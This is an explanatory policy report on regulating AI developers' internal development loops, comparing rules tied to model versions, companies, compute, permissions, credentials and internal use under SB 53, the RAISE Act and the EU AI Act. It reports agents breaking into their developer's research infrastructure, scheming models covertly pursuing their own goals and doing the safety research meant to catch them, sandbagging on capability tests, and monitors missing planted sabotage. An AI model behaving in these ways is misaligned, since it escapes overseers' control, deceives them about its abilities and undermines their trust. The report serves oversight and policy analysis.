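# Governing AI development through compute, permissions, credentials and internal use

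## What a development loop is and where a rule can attach

Companies that make large AI models now use those models to help build, train and test the next ones, in a repeated cycle called the development loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such a loop and have published figures on how much of their research work AI now does. Much of that activity involves models that nobody outside the company can use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that policymakers had concentrated on models offered to outsiders and were overlooking "internal deployment", which the paper defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. Internal use, a plainer name for the same thing, includes using a model for research on later models.

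A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account in which a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge body of unstructured data, and then draws out particular skills with techniques such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Compute is the computing power used for all of this. People count it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

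Engineers save the weights at intervals during and after training, and each saved state is a checkpoint. A company can use a checkpoint in its own projects without releasing it. A model version is one fixed set of weights with a name or release number, and someone can test and approve it as a unit.

An agent is a model running in software that lets it act over many steps. It can open files, run programs, start jobs on a computing cluster, read the results and continue. Thousands of agents can run on the same weights at once, so a company that swaps in a new checkpoint changes all of them together.

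### Once round the loop

Suppose a researcher gives an agent the team's training code and asks it to make the code run faster. The agent proposes a change, writes it and launches an experiment that trains a small model with the new code and times the run. It keeps or drops the change based on the result, then tries another. After some hours it returns the version that worked best. An engineer reviews the change and merges it into the shared codebase, and the next large training run uses it. That run produces a checkpoint, which the company tests and then uses to run its agents. The agent that takes on the next speed problem therefore runs on a model that the earlier agent's change helped to train.

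Anthropic uses a small version of the middle part as a standard test of its models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 sped up a small training program about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These figures are useful for comparing models on the same task, but they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training.

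Real research has more steps, and any of them can delay the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers designing improvements, writing tests to judge them, building the infrastructure to try them at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merging the winning ideas into a core training run. To see which of these jobs agents do, OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output.

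People still choose the problems, judge which ideas and results deserve more compute, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They also intervene while agents are working. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how small the human role can get under favourable conditions. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Anthropic reports that a group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of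 compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and problems with a ready-made score are among the easiest to hand over. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

It is less clear whether agents could also take over the choosing. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The models improved on this measure, but their suggestions won only about 20% of the time on another 127 moments where the human's move was already strong.

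Agents write code faster than people can read it, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. A rule that relies on human review therefore depends on the step that a busy developer has most reason to reduce.

### What developers report about themselves

The best-known figures on the scale of the loop come from the companies that run it, and they measure different things.

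By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The count covers lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the multiple almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

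In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular public reporting on how much AI research is done by AI. The company rated its own work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work stood at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic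 derived the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages.

OpenAI measures time instead. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. An agent can run for eight hours and fail, so this ratio measures activity rather than output.

Outsiders have had one good look, when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), added that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to model training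 on its own. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge of AI R&D automation as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data, mostly test scores, may not reflect automation in practice. The self-reported numbers are good enough to establish that the loop exists and is large, but they are a poor basis for estimating how fast it runs.

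### Seven places to attach a rule

To start an experiment, the agent with the speed problem sends a request to the job scheduler, the program that allocates time on the cluster. The request includes a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that proves the agent's identity or what it is allowed to access. The scheduler then checks the agent's permissions, the rules on which actions it may take on which resource. For example, the agent may be allowed to start jobs on at most 64 chips. The scheduler is an enforcement point because it can allow or refuse the request.

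Anthropic's internal platform has a broader enforcement point. Raj reports that an online monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That comes to a little over 20,000 blocked actions in the month. Another system examines the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Software therefore makes nearly all the decisions about single actions, so a rule at that level has to take a form that software can apply.

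A rule can attach to any of seven objects.

| Object | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer must complete a risk assessment before it sells a named model. |
| Company | A large developer must admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it with access like an employee's. |
| Capability (what a model can do, as measured by tests) | A model that tests as highly skilled at cyberattack may run only in high-security research environments. |
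| Compute | A training job above 10^24 FLOP needs a second person's approval. |
| Permission | An agent may read the training code but may not edit the tests that judge its work. |
| Credential | An agent's key stops working when its task ends. |
| Use | A new checkpoint may not help to improve later models until 30 days after its training. |

Some of these rules resemble real proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their successors without people. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so his policy proposal also reflects the preferences of a regulated party. Stix and colleagues suggest another rule on use, tiered access inside the company, which would give staff an advanced model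 only if their work requires it. The compute, permission and credential rules in the table are illustrations, as is the 30-day waiting period.

Most workable rules combine two of the objects, because a rule needs both a trigger and something to restrict. The trigger is the measured condition that brings a control into force. It has to be a measurement because no obvious event can serve as the trigger. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable step and in some sense is already under way.

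OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows why what a rule restricts matters as much as what triggers it. On August 7 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. This evidence about a capability triggered a restriction on one model, requiring work with Astra to move to higher-security research environments. In the following week, OpenAI reports, the share of its chips working on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the drop, and total use in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. OpenAI reads this as researchers moving some experiments to models outside the restriction.

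If the aim was to contain Astra, the control worked, but it would have done little to slow the loop. Earlier, on July 20, OpenAI had shut down the container service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The company also paused that kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, so it is unclear how much of the fall the service restrictions caused. Still, researchers have fewer alternatives when a control applies to shared infrastructure than when it applies to one model.

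### A fictional developer

Estimating what such controls would cost, or how much they would catch, requires figures that companies do not publish together. The following example therefore uses invented figures for a hypothetical developer.

It has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in actual work. The whole fleet therefore delivers

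100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and over the 86,400 seconds of a day about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. In the other unit that is 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The same fleet does the large training runs, the small experiments and the running of the agents themselves, so compute that goes to one is not available for the others.

The developer runs 20,000 agents around the clock, or 480,000 agent-hours a day. Every two weeks it puts a new checkpoint into internal use, and all the agents switch to it. Between switches, the fleet delivers about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the agents work 6.7 million hours.

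## Why rules tied to model versions miss the loop

Over 26 weeks, the fictional developer puts 13 checkpoints into internal use. Suppose it releases only the thirteenth, on the day its own agents switch to it. A regulator who checks models at release examines only that one. By then, agents running on the other 12 have worked about 80 million hours, and some of that work went into building the thirteenth.

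The case against relying on version rules alone has four premises:

1. A rule tied to a model version needs a fixed object to test and a moment at which someone approves it.
2. In a development loop the object keeps changing, often without any such moment.
3. A model can cause harm before its release.
4. The same weights are more or less dangerous depending on the access that people give them.

If all four hold, a law with only version rules will miss much of what a developer does with its models, though those rules could still be worth having.

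### A fixed object and a moment of approval

Under much product law, an assessor tests a stable product at a set point, certifies it and rechecks it periodically. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that AI laws have inherited this approach, along with the assumption that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it. The approach suits models on sale fairly well, because customers build their own software around a model and need it to stay the same. Companies have no such reason to keep internal models stable. Engineers can fine-tune one (train it further on narrower material) on the company's own code, connect it to new tools, or split it into variants that then develop separately. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes daily through February. By March it may be substantially more capable,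 though no single change looked large enough to report.

This argument rests on how engineers work. The paper has no measurements of how often companies alter their internal models or how much capabilities change between alterations. A law could require the developer to test every checkpoint, since each one is a fixed object, but testing takes time. If a full assessment takes four weeks (another invented figure), the fictional developer's agents will have moved on by two checkpoints when the results arrive. The developer could hold each checkpoint back until its results are in, but the rule would then impose a four-week waiting period on every improvement.

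Successive checkpoints resemble each other, and the last is probably the most capable, so a test of the thirteenth gives a rough upper limit on what the other 12 could do. The regulator therefore learns more about capabilities than the figure of one in 13 implies. But it learns this too late to restrict the earlier checkpoints, and it learns little about any fault that later training removed. The public version may also behave differently from those inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. A test of a public model that refuses dangerous requests does not show how these models behave.

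Legislators cannot easily solve this problem by defining "new model". Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask what should count as one when developers make models by fine-tuning and combining old ones, or by changing the software around them. A strict definition would require a disclosure for every minor tweak, while a loose one could miss the changes that matter, since nobody is sure which technical features produce the serious risks.

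### Harm before release

Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which a model could do great damage without leaving the company. One is loss of control. A company might unknowingly automate its research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. As staff hand over more research, the model gains access to more resources and may end up doing the safety research meant to catch it. The other is a concentration of power, in which internal automation speeds up a company's progress so much that it gains enormous economic and political influence before anyone outside notices.

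The same paper predicts that companies will have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so the first company to automate their work can use its lead to get further ahead. If companies did withdraw their best models from sale, a rule that applied at release would cover fewer and fewer of the models that matter most. This forecast is based on incentives, and companies also have an incentive to keep selling access, which brings in the money that pays for the chips.

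Stix and colleagues offer only scenarios, but a model doesn't have to scheme to be dangerous before release. A thief can steal its weights. An agent under test can break into systems it isn't authorized to access, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The California and New York legislatures have in effect accepted this point, since both define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.

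### The same weights with different access

An internal research agent can run code on the developer's servers, which a customer's chatbot built on the same weights cannot do. The agent may also call on other AI systems. Kwon and Casper add that employees with the right permissions can rewrite an internal system's instructions, and so could make it cause harm through malice or carelessness.

Combining models causes a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, alongside a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, but the agent could draw on the weaker model's knowledge. Test results also depend on how much computing a model may use while answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reliably did better on many tasks when it had longer to work on them. A test therefore measures a set of weights together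 with the tools and amount of computing available during the test.

An approval can carry conditions, much as a regulator approves a drug for a stated use at a stated dose. A regulator might approve a checkpoint for use with a listed set of tools and require a new approval when the list changes. This design is sensible, but most of the protection would come from the list, which is a set of permissions.

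### California and New York

Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act, two state laws and an unpassed federal bill, and found three kinds of gap. A law's scope may be unclear, so a company can argue that its internal systems fall outside it. A law may require assessments at fixed points, although the system changes between them. And regulators may lack information, because internal use produces no customer complaints, press coverage or outside research to alert them.

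Stix and colleagues, who reviewed over 20 enacted and proposed texts in 2025, were more hopeful about scope because they found that a court could read "deploy" in most of them to cover more than public or commercial release. The state laws that followed rule out that reading. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the third party receives it mainly for development or evaluation. New York's RAISE Act has the same definition. Both laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a checkpoint that stays inside the company never requires one.

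Both laws deal with internal use separately. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, how it manages risk from internal use (including the risk that a model circumvents oversight), and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The company must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

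Neither law defines "extensively", which Kwon and Casper treat as a critical ambiguity. The fictional developer's 480,000 agent-hours a day would surely count, but 50 agents on a new checkpoint for a week might not. But the word appears only in the provision on reviewing assessments. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries apply no matter how small the use is.

The threshold itself is 10^26 operations, and it includes later training. Both laws add the compute for the original run to the compute for any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose the fictional developer's first model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and each new checkpoint adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of further training. The fourth checkpoint has then used

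9 × 10^25 + 4 × (3 × 10^24) = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP,

so it and the nine after it are frontier models. If the laws counted only the original run, none of the 13 would be.

The counting rule does not cover everything the loop produces. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a model above the threshold to discover a better architecture, then trains a new model on that architecture with less compute. They ask whether the new model should inherit the old one's status. Under the wording of the two state laws, it apparently would not, because the laws count compute used to modify a preceding model, and this model is trained from scratch. The company would still be a large frontier developer, but its framework only has to cover its frontier models, which would not include the new one.

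The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still differs from SB 53 in several places.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
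|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing it or having reason to believe it |
| Register of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
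| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A quarterly summary from the fictional developer would span six or seven checkpoints. That is far better than one in 13, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law gives the state the underlying test data or an independent way to check the company's account. New York's disclosure statement identifies a company's owners, offices and contacts, but contains nothing about its models. The New York office could add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new statute.

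Incident reporting is also narrow. Developers must note in each report whether internal use was involved, but a critical safety incident generally means death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an unreleased agent broke into another company's network without injuring or deceiving anyone, its developer would probably not have to report the break-in as a critical safety incident.

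Both laws also leave the standard of care largely to the developer. The developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants a federal statute, says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The text of these two laws, at least, supports that claim.

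### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service. Its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose" (Springlex, 2024). Kwon and Casper conclude that a company running its own system inside the EU comes under the Act even if it never sells that system. But the own use must be in the Union, and a developer whose agents do all their research in California is not obviously using them there.

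The Act also has exemptions for research. One covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development would not qualify. Another covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Apollo Research, which published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reads this as the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, pretraining a checkpoint is exempt, but using it on the company's cluster is not. The European Commission's overview of the Act describes the exemption more loosely, as covering research, development and prototyping before release on the market, which would favour a company that never released a model.

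It is less clear whether the Act covers internal use of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Apollo Research concedes that the relevant article mentions only placing them on the market, so a company could argue that putting one into internal service does not count. Kwon and Casper answer with recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal agent is a model built into a system, so on this reading the Act would cover most internal models in serious use.

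But the recital, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, goes on to exempt a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most consequential general-purpose models, should always carry the relevant obligations. Finally, it excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that a checkpoint used only to help build the next model fits this last description exactly, while a regulator could argue that it does operational work all day and carries systemic risk. The recital supports both readings, and it cannot settle the matter alone because recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not operative rules.

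The Act's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they comply, comes closest to addressing changes in models and access. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. They must also update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, and the Code's examples include access to additional tools and more compute at the time of use. But the developer decides what is material, so a series of small changes may never require an update. The detailed model reports are also due only when a model goes on the market. For a model kept inside the company, the regulator mostly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

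Enacted law does address internal use, and for large developers in California and New York the question of scope is mostly settled. Kwon and Casper worry that regulators cannot demand information from companies they do not know the law covers, but this seems a minor obstacle because Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. The harder problem is that even a regulator who knows which companies to watch cannot tell which checkpoints they are running or what access those checkpoints have.

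### Where version rules work

Rules tied to model versions have advantages, mostly because a version's weights are fixed. If two assessors disagree about whether a model can help with a cyberattack, they can run the same test on the same weights and find out who is right. If the weights have changed, neither can show that the other made a mistake. After an accident, investigators can rerun the version that was in use. A named release also has a date and someone who approved it, which makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody was responsible.

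These advantages are greatest at public release. One decision then exposes millions of people to the same weights, and if the developer publishes those weights, nobody can recall them. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters of model rules also argue that such rules put the burden of compliance on a few developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that training compute, a common basis for choosing which models to regulate, is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small companies. That advantage is partly historical. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) links it to the years when developers gained capabilities mainly by scaling up pretraining, which let regulators follow progress by tracking scarce chips and energy.

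Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how drugs and banks are regulated. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, which works because development is slow and nothing the firm does after a pill leaves the factory usually makes that pill riskier. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. A released model with fixed weights only partly resembles the pill, since users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. An internal checkpoint is much more like the bank's product, since it can gain new tools one week and be replaced by a successor the next.

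Version labels are still useful inside the loop as records. If the fictional developer logs which checkpoint each agent was running, an investigator who finds a bad change in the training code can trace it to the checkpoint that produced it, even if no one had to approve that checkpoint in advance.

### Regulating the company

The most developed alternative to regulating models is to regulate the companies that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this for large AI developers, and their sample wording would cover any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and a legislator with no technical training can understand a spending threshold.

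This avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any model it was "training, storing, or deploying". Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Such a duty would cover all 13 of the fictional developer's checkpoints, and the developer could not escape it by renaming or merging them. The duty could also cover dangers that no model test would find, such as a spy stealing an algorithm, an employee sabotaging the safety systems, or managers quietly abolishing an internal check.

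A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that it would be easy to spot among so few firms. California and New York already count affiliates' revenue together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer. The loop makes this problem worse. If automated research makes powerful models cheaper to build, a company could reach today's frontier for far less than $1 billion, and a spending threshold would go out of date for much the same reason as a compute threshold.

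They also argue against regulating uses. Their main example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. They suggest it might have applied to a small firm that merely advertised a vacancy on social media. They object that such a law covers countless uses by people who cannot inspect the model. This objection has little force against rules on how a developer uses its own models in research, because the developer is the only user, it has the weights, and the kinds of use are few.

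State laws have already moved partly toward regulating companies rather than individual models. New York first defined a large developer by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records the switch to the $500 million revenue test. New York and California now both combine a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies, and impose some duties on the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this general kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

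They take no position on what the company must do, and say they may disagree with each other. The possibilities they list range from publishing information to the constant inspection and licensing that governments impose on nuclear power plants, with a chief risk officer or independent auditors in between. A later proposal, discussed in Lawfare, would leave the decision to a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

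Stix and colleagues are more specific, although they address companies rather than legislators. Before using a highly advanced model internally, a company would test it for scheming and write a system card, a document describing its capabilities, test results and safeguards. The company would share the card with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. A dedicated team would supervise the model's use, a separate board would oversee the decisions, and the company would prepare emergency plans with the government. Much of this would work well as company-level duties, but the system card brings back the moment of approval at an earlier stage. The fictional developer would have to write 13 cards in 26 weeks or decide which checkpoints differ enough to need one. A company-level duty to report a "substantial capability gain" would require the same decision.

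## Choosing the measurements that bring a control into force

Someone has to decide whether a checkpoint differs enough from the last one to need a new test or a tighter limit, and a developer in a hurry will be inclined to say it doesn't. A trigger ties the control to a number, which settles part of that question in advance. IFP, a think tank that advises American policymakers, also sees a political advantage. Many people who disagree about slowing AI research disagree mainly about how far automation will go and how much it will speed things up, so they might all accept a rule that takes effect only past a stated threshold. IFP suggests that a company past the threshold should have incentives to move staff and compute out of the riskiest automated research and into safety work or products for customers.

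The main candidates differ in what they measure and in how easily a developer could manipulate them.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic spent on a model | Anyone with the cluster's job records | Get the same capability from less training |
| Revenue or research spending | Size of the company | Accountants | Move money between affiliates |
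| Dangerous-capability tests | What a model can do in one field | Anyone with the tests and good access to the model | Test with poor tools or too little time |
| AI's share of research | Who does the work | Someone with the company's work records | Relabel tasks, or add low-value agent work |
| Speed-up of research | The pace of progress and AI's part in it | Someone with data on unreleased models | Choose a convenient baseline or set of benchmarks |

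### Compute and money

Training compute is a count of operations that a developer can calculate before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If better methods halved it every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it.

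METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If so, a regulator watching only the growth of compute would have seen nothing unusual. Some sceptics disagree about the role of compute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, cites the observation that spending on compute seems to drive Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than its capabilities. Both claims could be true if steady growth in compute accounts for most of each year's progress and something else accounts for the change in pace.

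Revenue and research spending are even easier to audit, but they barely indicate how dangerous a company's models are. A company's accounts look the same the day before and the day after it trains a model that can hack into power stations. Financial thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to choose which companies have duties, but a poor way to decide when a particular control should start.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

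OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capabilities, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Models at either level need safeguards before release, but those at Critical also need them during development, so the Critical level covers internal use.

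OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra on August 7, 2026, and named it the company's first Critical model on September 1. If OpenAI had waited for that finding before restricting work, the model would have stayed under weaker controls for another 25 days, which is nearly two checkpoints at the fictional developer. A trigger therefore works better if it takes effect when a developer cannot rule out that a model is Critical, rather than when the developer has shown that it is.

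Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, and an outsider with adequate access can repeat them. But a low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The model may lack the skill, or it may be deliberately underperforming to hide what it can do. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) discuss this second possibility, called sandbagging, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The testers may also have given the model bad tools and too little time. A rule therefore has to specify the tools and computing the test will use, or a developer can get a low score by providing too little of either.

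Delaney and colleagues also recommend a relative trigger, under which a developer would write a new risk report whenever it put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available internally on February 24, 2026, and announced on April 7. A quarterly reporting schedule could have missed that entire six-week period. However, "substantially" still has to be defined with a number, and tests of single fields such as cyberattack or virology don't provide one for general progress.

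### How much of the research AI does

Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking automation directly, including how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert the work, and the capital share of research spending (the fraction that goes to things like chips rather than people).

The capital share is easy to calculate but also easy to misread. Suppose the fictional developer's chips cost $2 an hour and it employs 1,000 researchers at $2 million a year each. It then spends $4.8 million a day on compute and about $5.5 million on researchers, for a capital share of 47%. If the price of chip time doubles, the share rises to 64%, even though agents have not taken over any work. A regulator would need to separate changes in price from changes in quantity before treating a rise in the share as automation.

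Anthropic's automation index, the source of the 26% figure for August, avoids that problem because it is based on ratings of the work itself. But Anthropic assigns those ratings, and only people with access to its internal records can check where it drew the line between "collaborates" and "leads".

AI's share of the work can also rise because agents add to the total. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Without AI, much of this kind of work would not have been done. If people do 100 units of research and agents add 100 units of cleanup, AI's share goes from zero to half while the people do the same work as before. A developer near a limit could lower its measured AI share by having an engineer nominally direct each step.

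*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published metrics such as the share of research done by AI, without proposing values that would trigger limits. Chan and colleagues don't offer a sharp cut-off either. This is understandable, since nobody knows whether 30% or 70% is dangerous. The share of research done by AI seems better suited to triggering a closer review than to stopping work.

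The oversight metrics that Chan and colleagues propose may make better triggers. In "oversight red-teaming", a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and sees whether the usual monitoring catches it. A rule could say that if the monitors miss more than one in ten planted attempts, agents lose permission to merge code until the rate improves. The one-in-ten threshold is invented, but it at least concerns something people care about, which is whether they would notice sabotage. The company could cheat by planting obvious sabotage, so somebody else would have to design the attempts.

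### How much faster the research goes

To measure its pace, Anthropic uses the AECI, its own version of a capabilities index from Epoch AI. Epoch's method treats models like students of unknown ability and benchmarks like exams of unknown difficulty. A model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D, has the expected score

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Epoch fits all the values together, so it can compare two models that took mostly different tests. To look for acceleration, a researcher plots each model's C against its date, fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first.

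METR compared the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models after October 2025 with the pace before it and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader judgement, based also on interviews and other internal data, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

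Staff surveys gave much larger numbers. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the best internal model estimated a multiple of about 12 in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey.

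Even honest answers of 12 would be compatible with a doubling. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI makes some tasks 12 times faster (s = 12), the overall pace doubles when those tasks originally took about 55% of the time (f ≈ 0.55). The remaining 45% might be spent waiting for training runs to finish or deciding what to train. This model is crude, but it shows why a trigger should not depend on how productive people feel.

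According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. IFP notes that Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. This doesn't refute METR's figure, because Epoch cannot test models that Anthropic keeps internal, and its finding concerns AI progress in general. One company can speed up without changing the overall trend.

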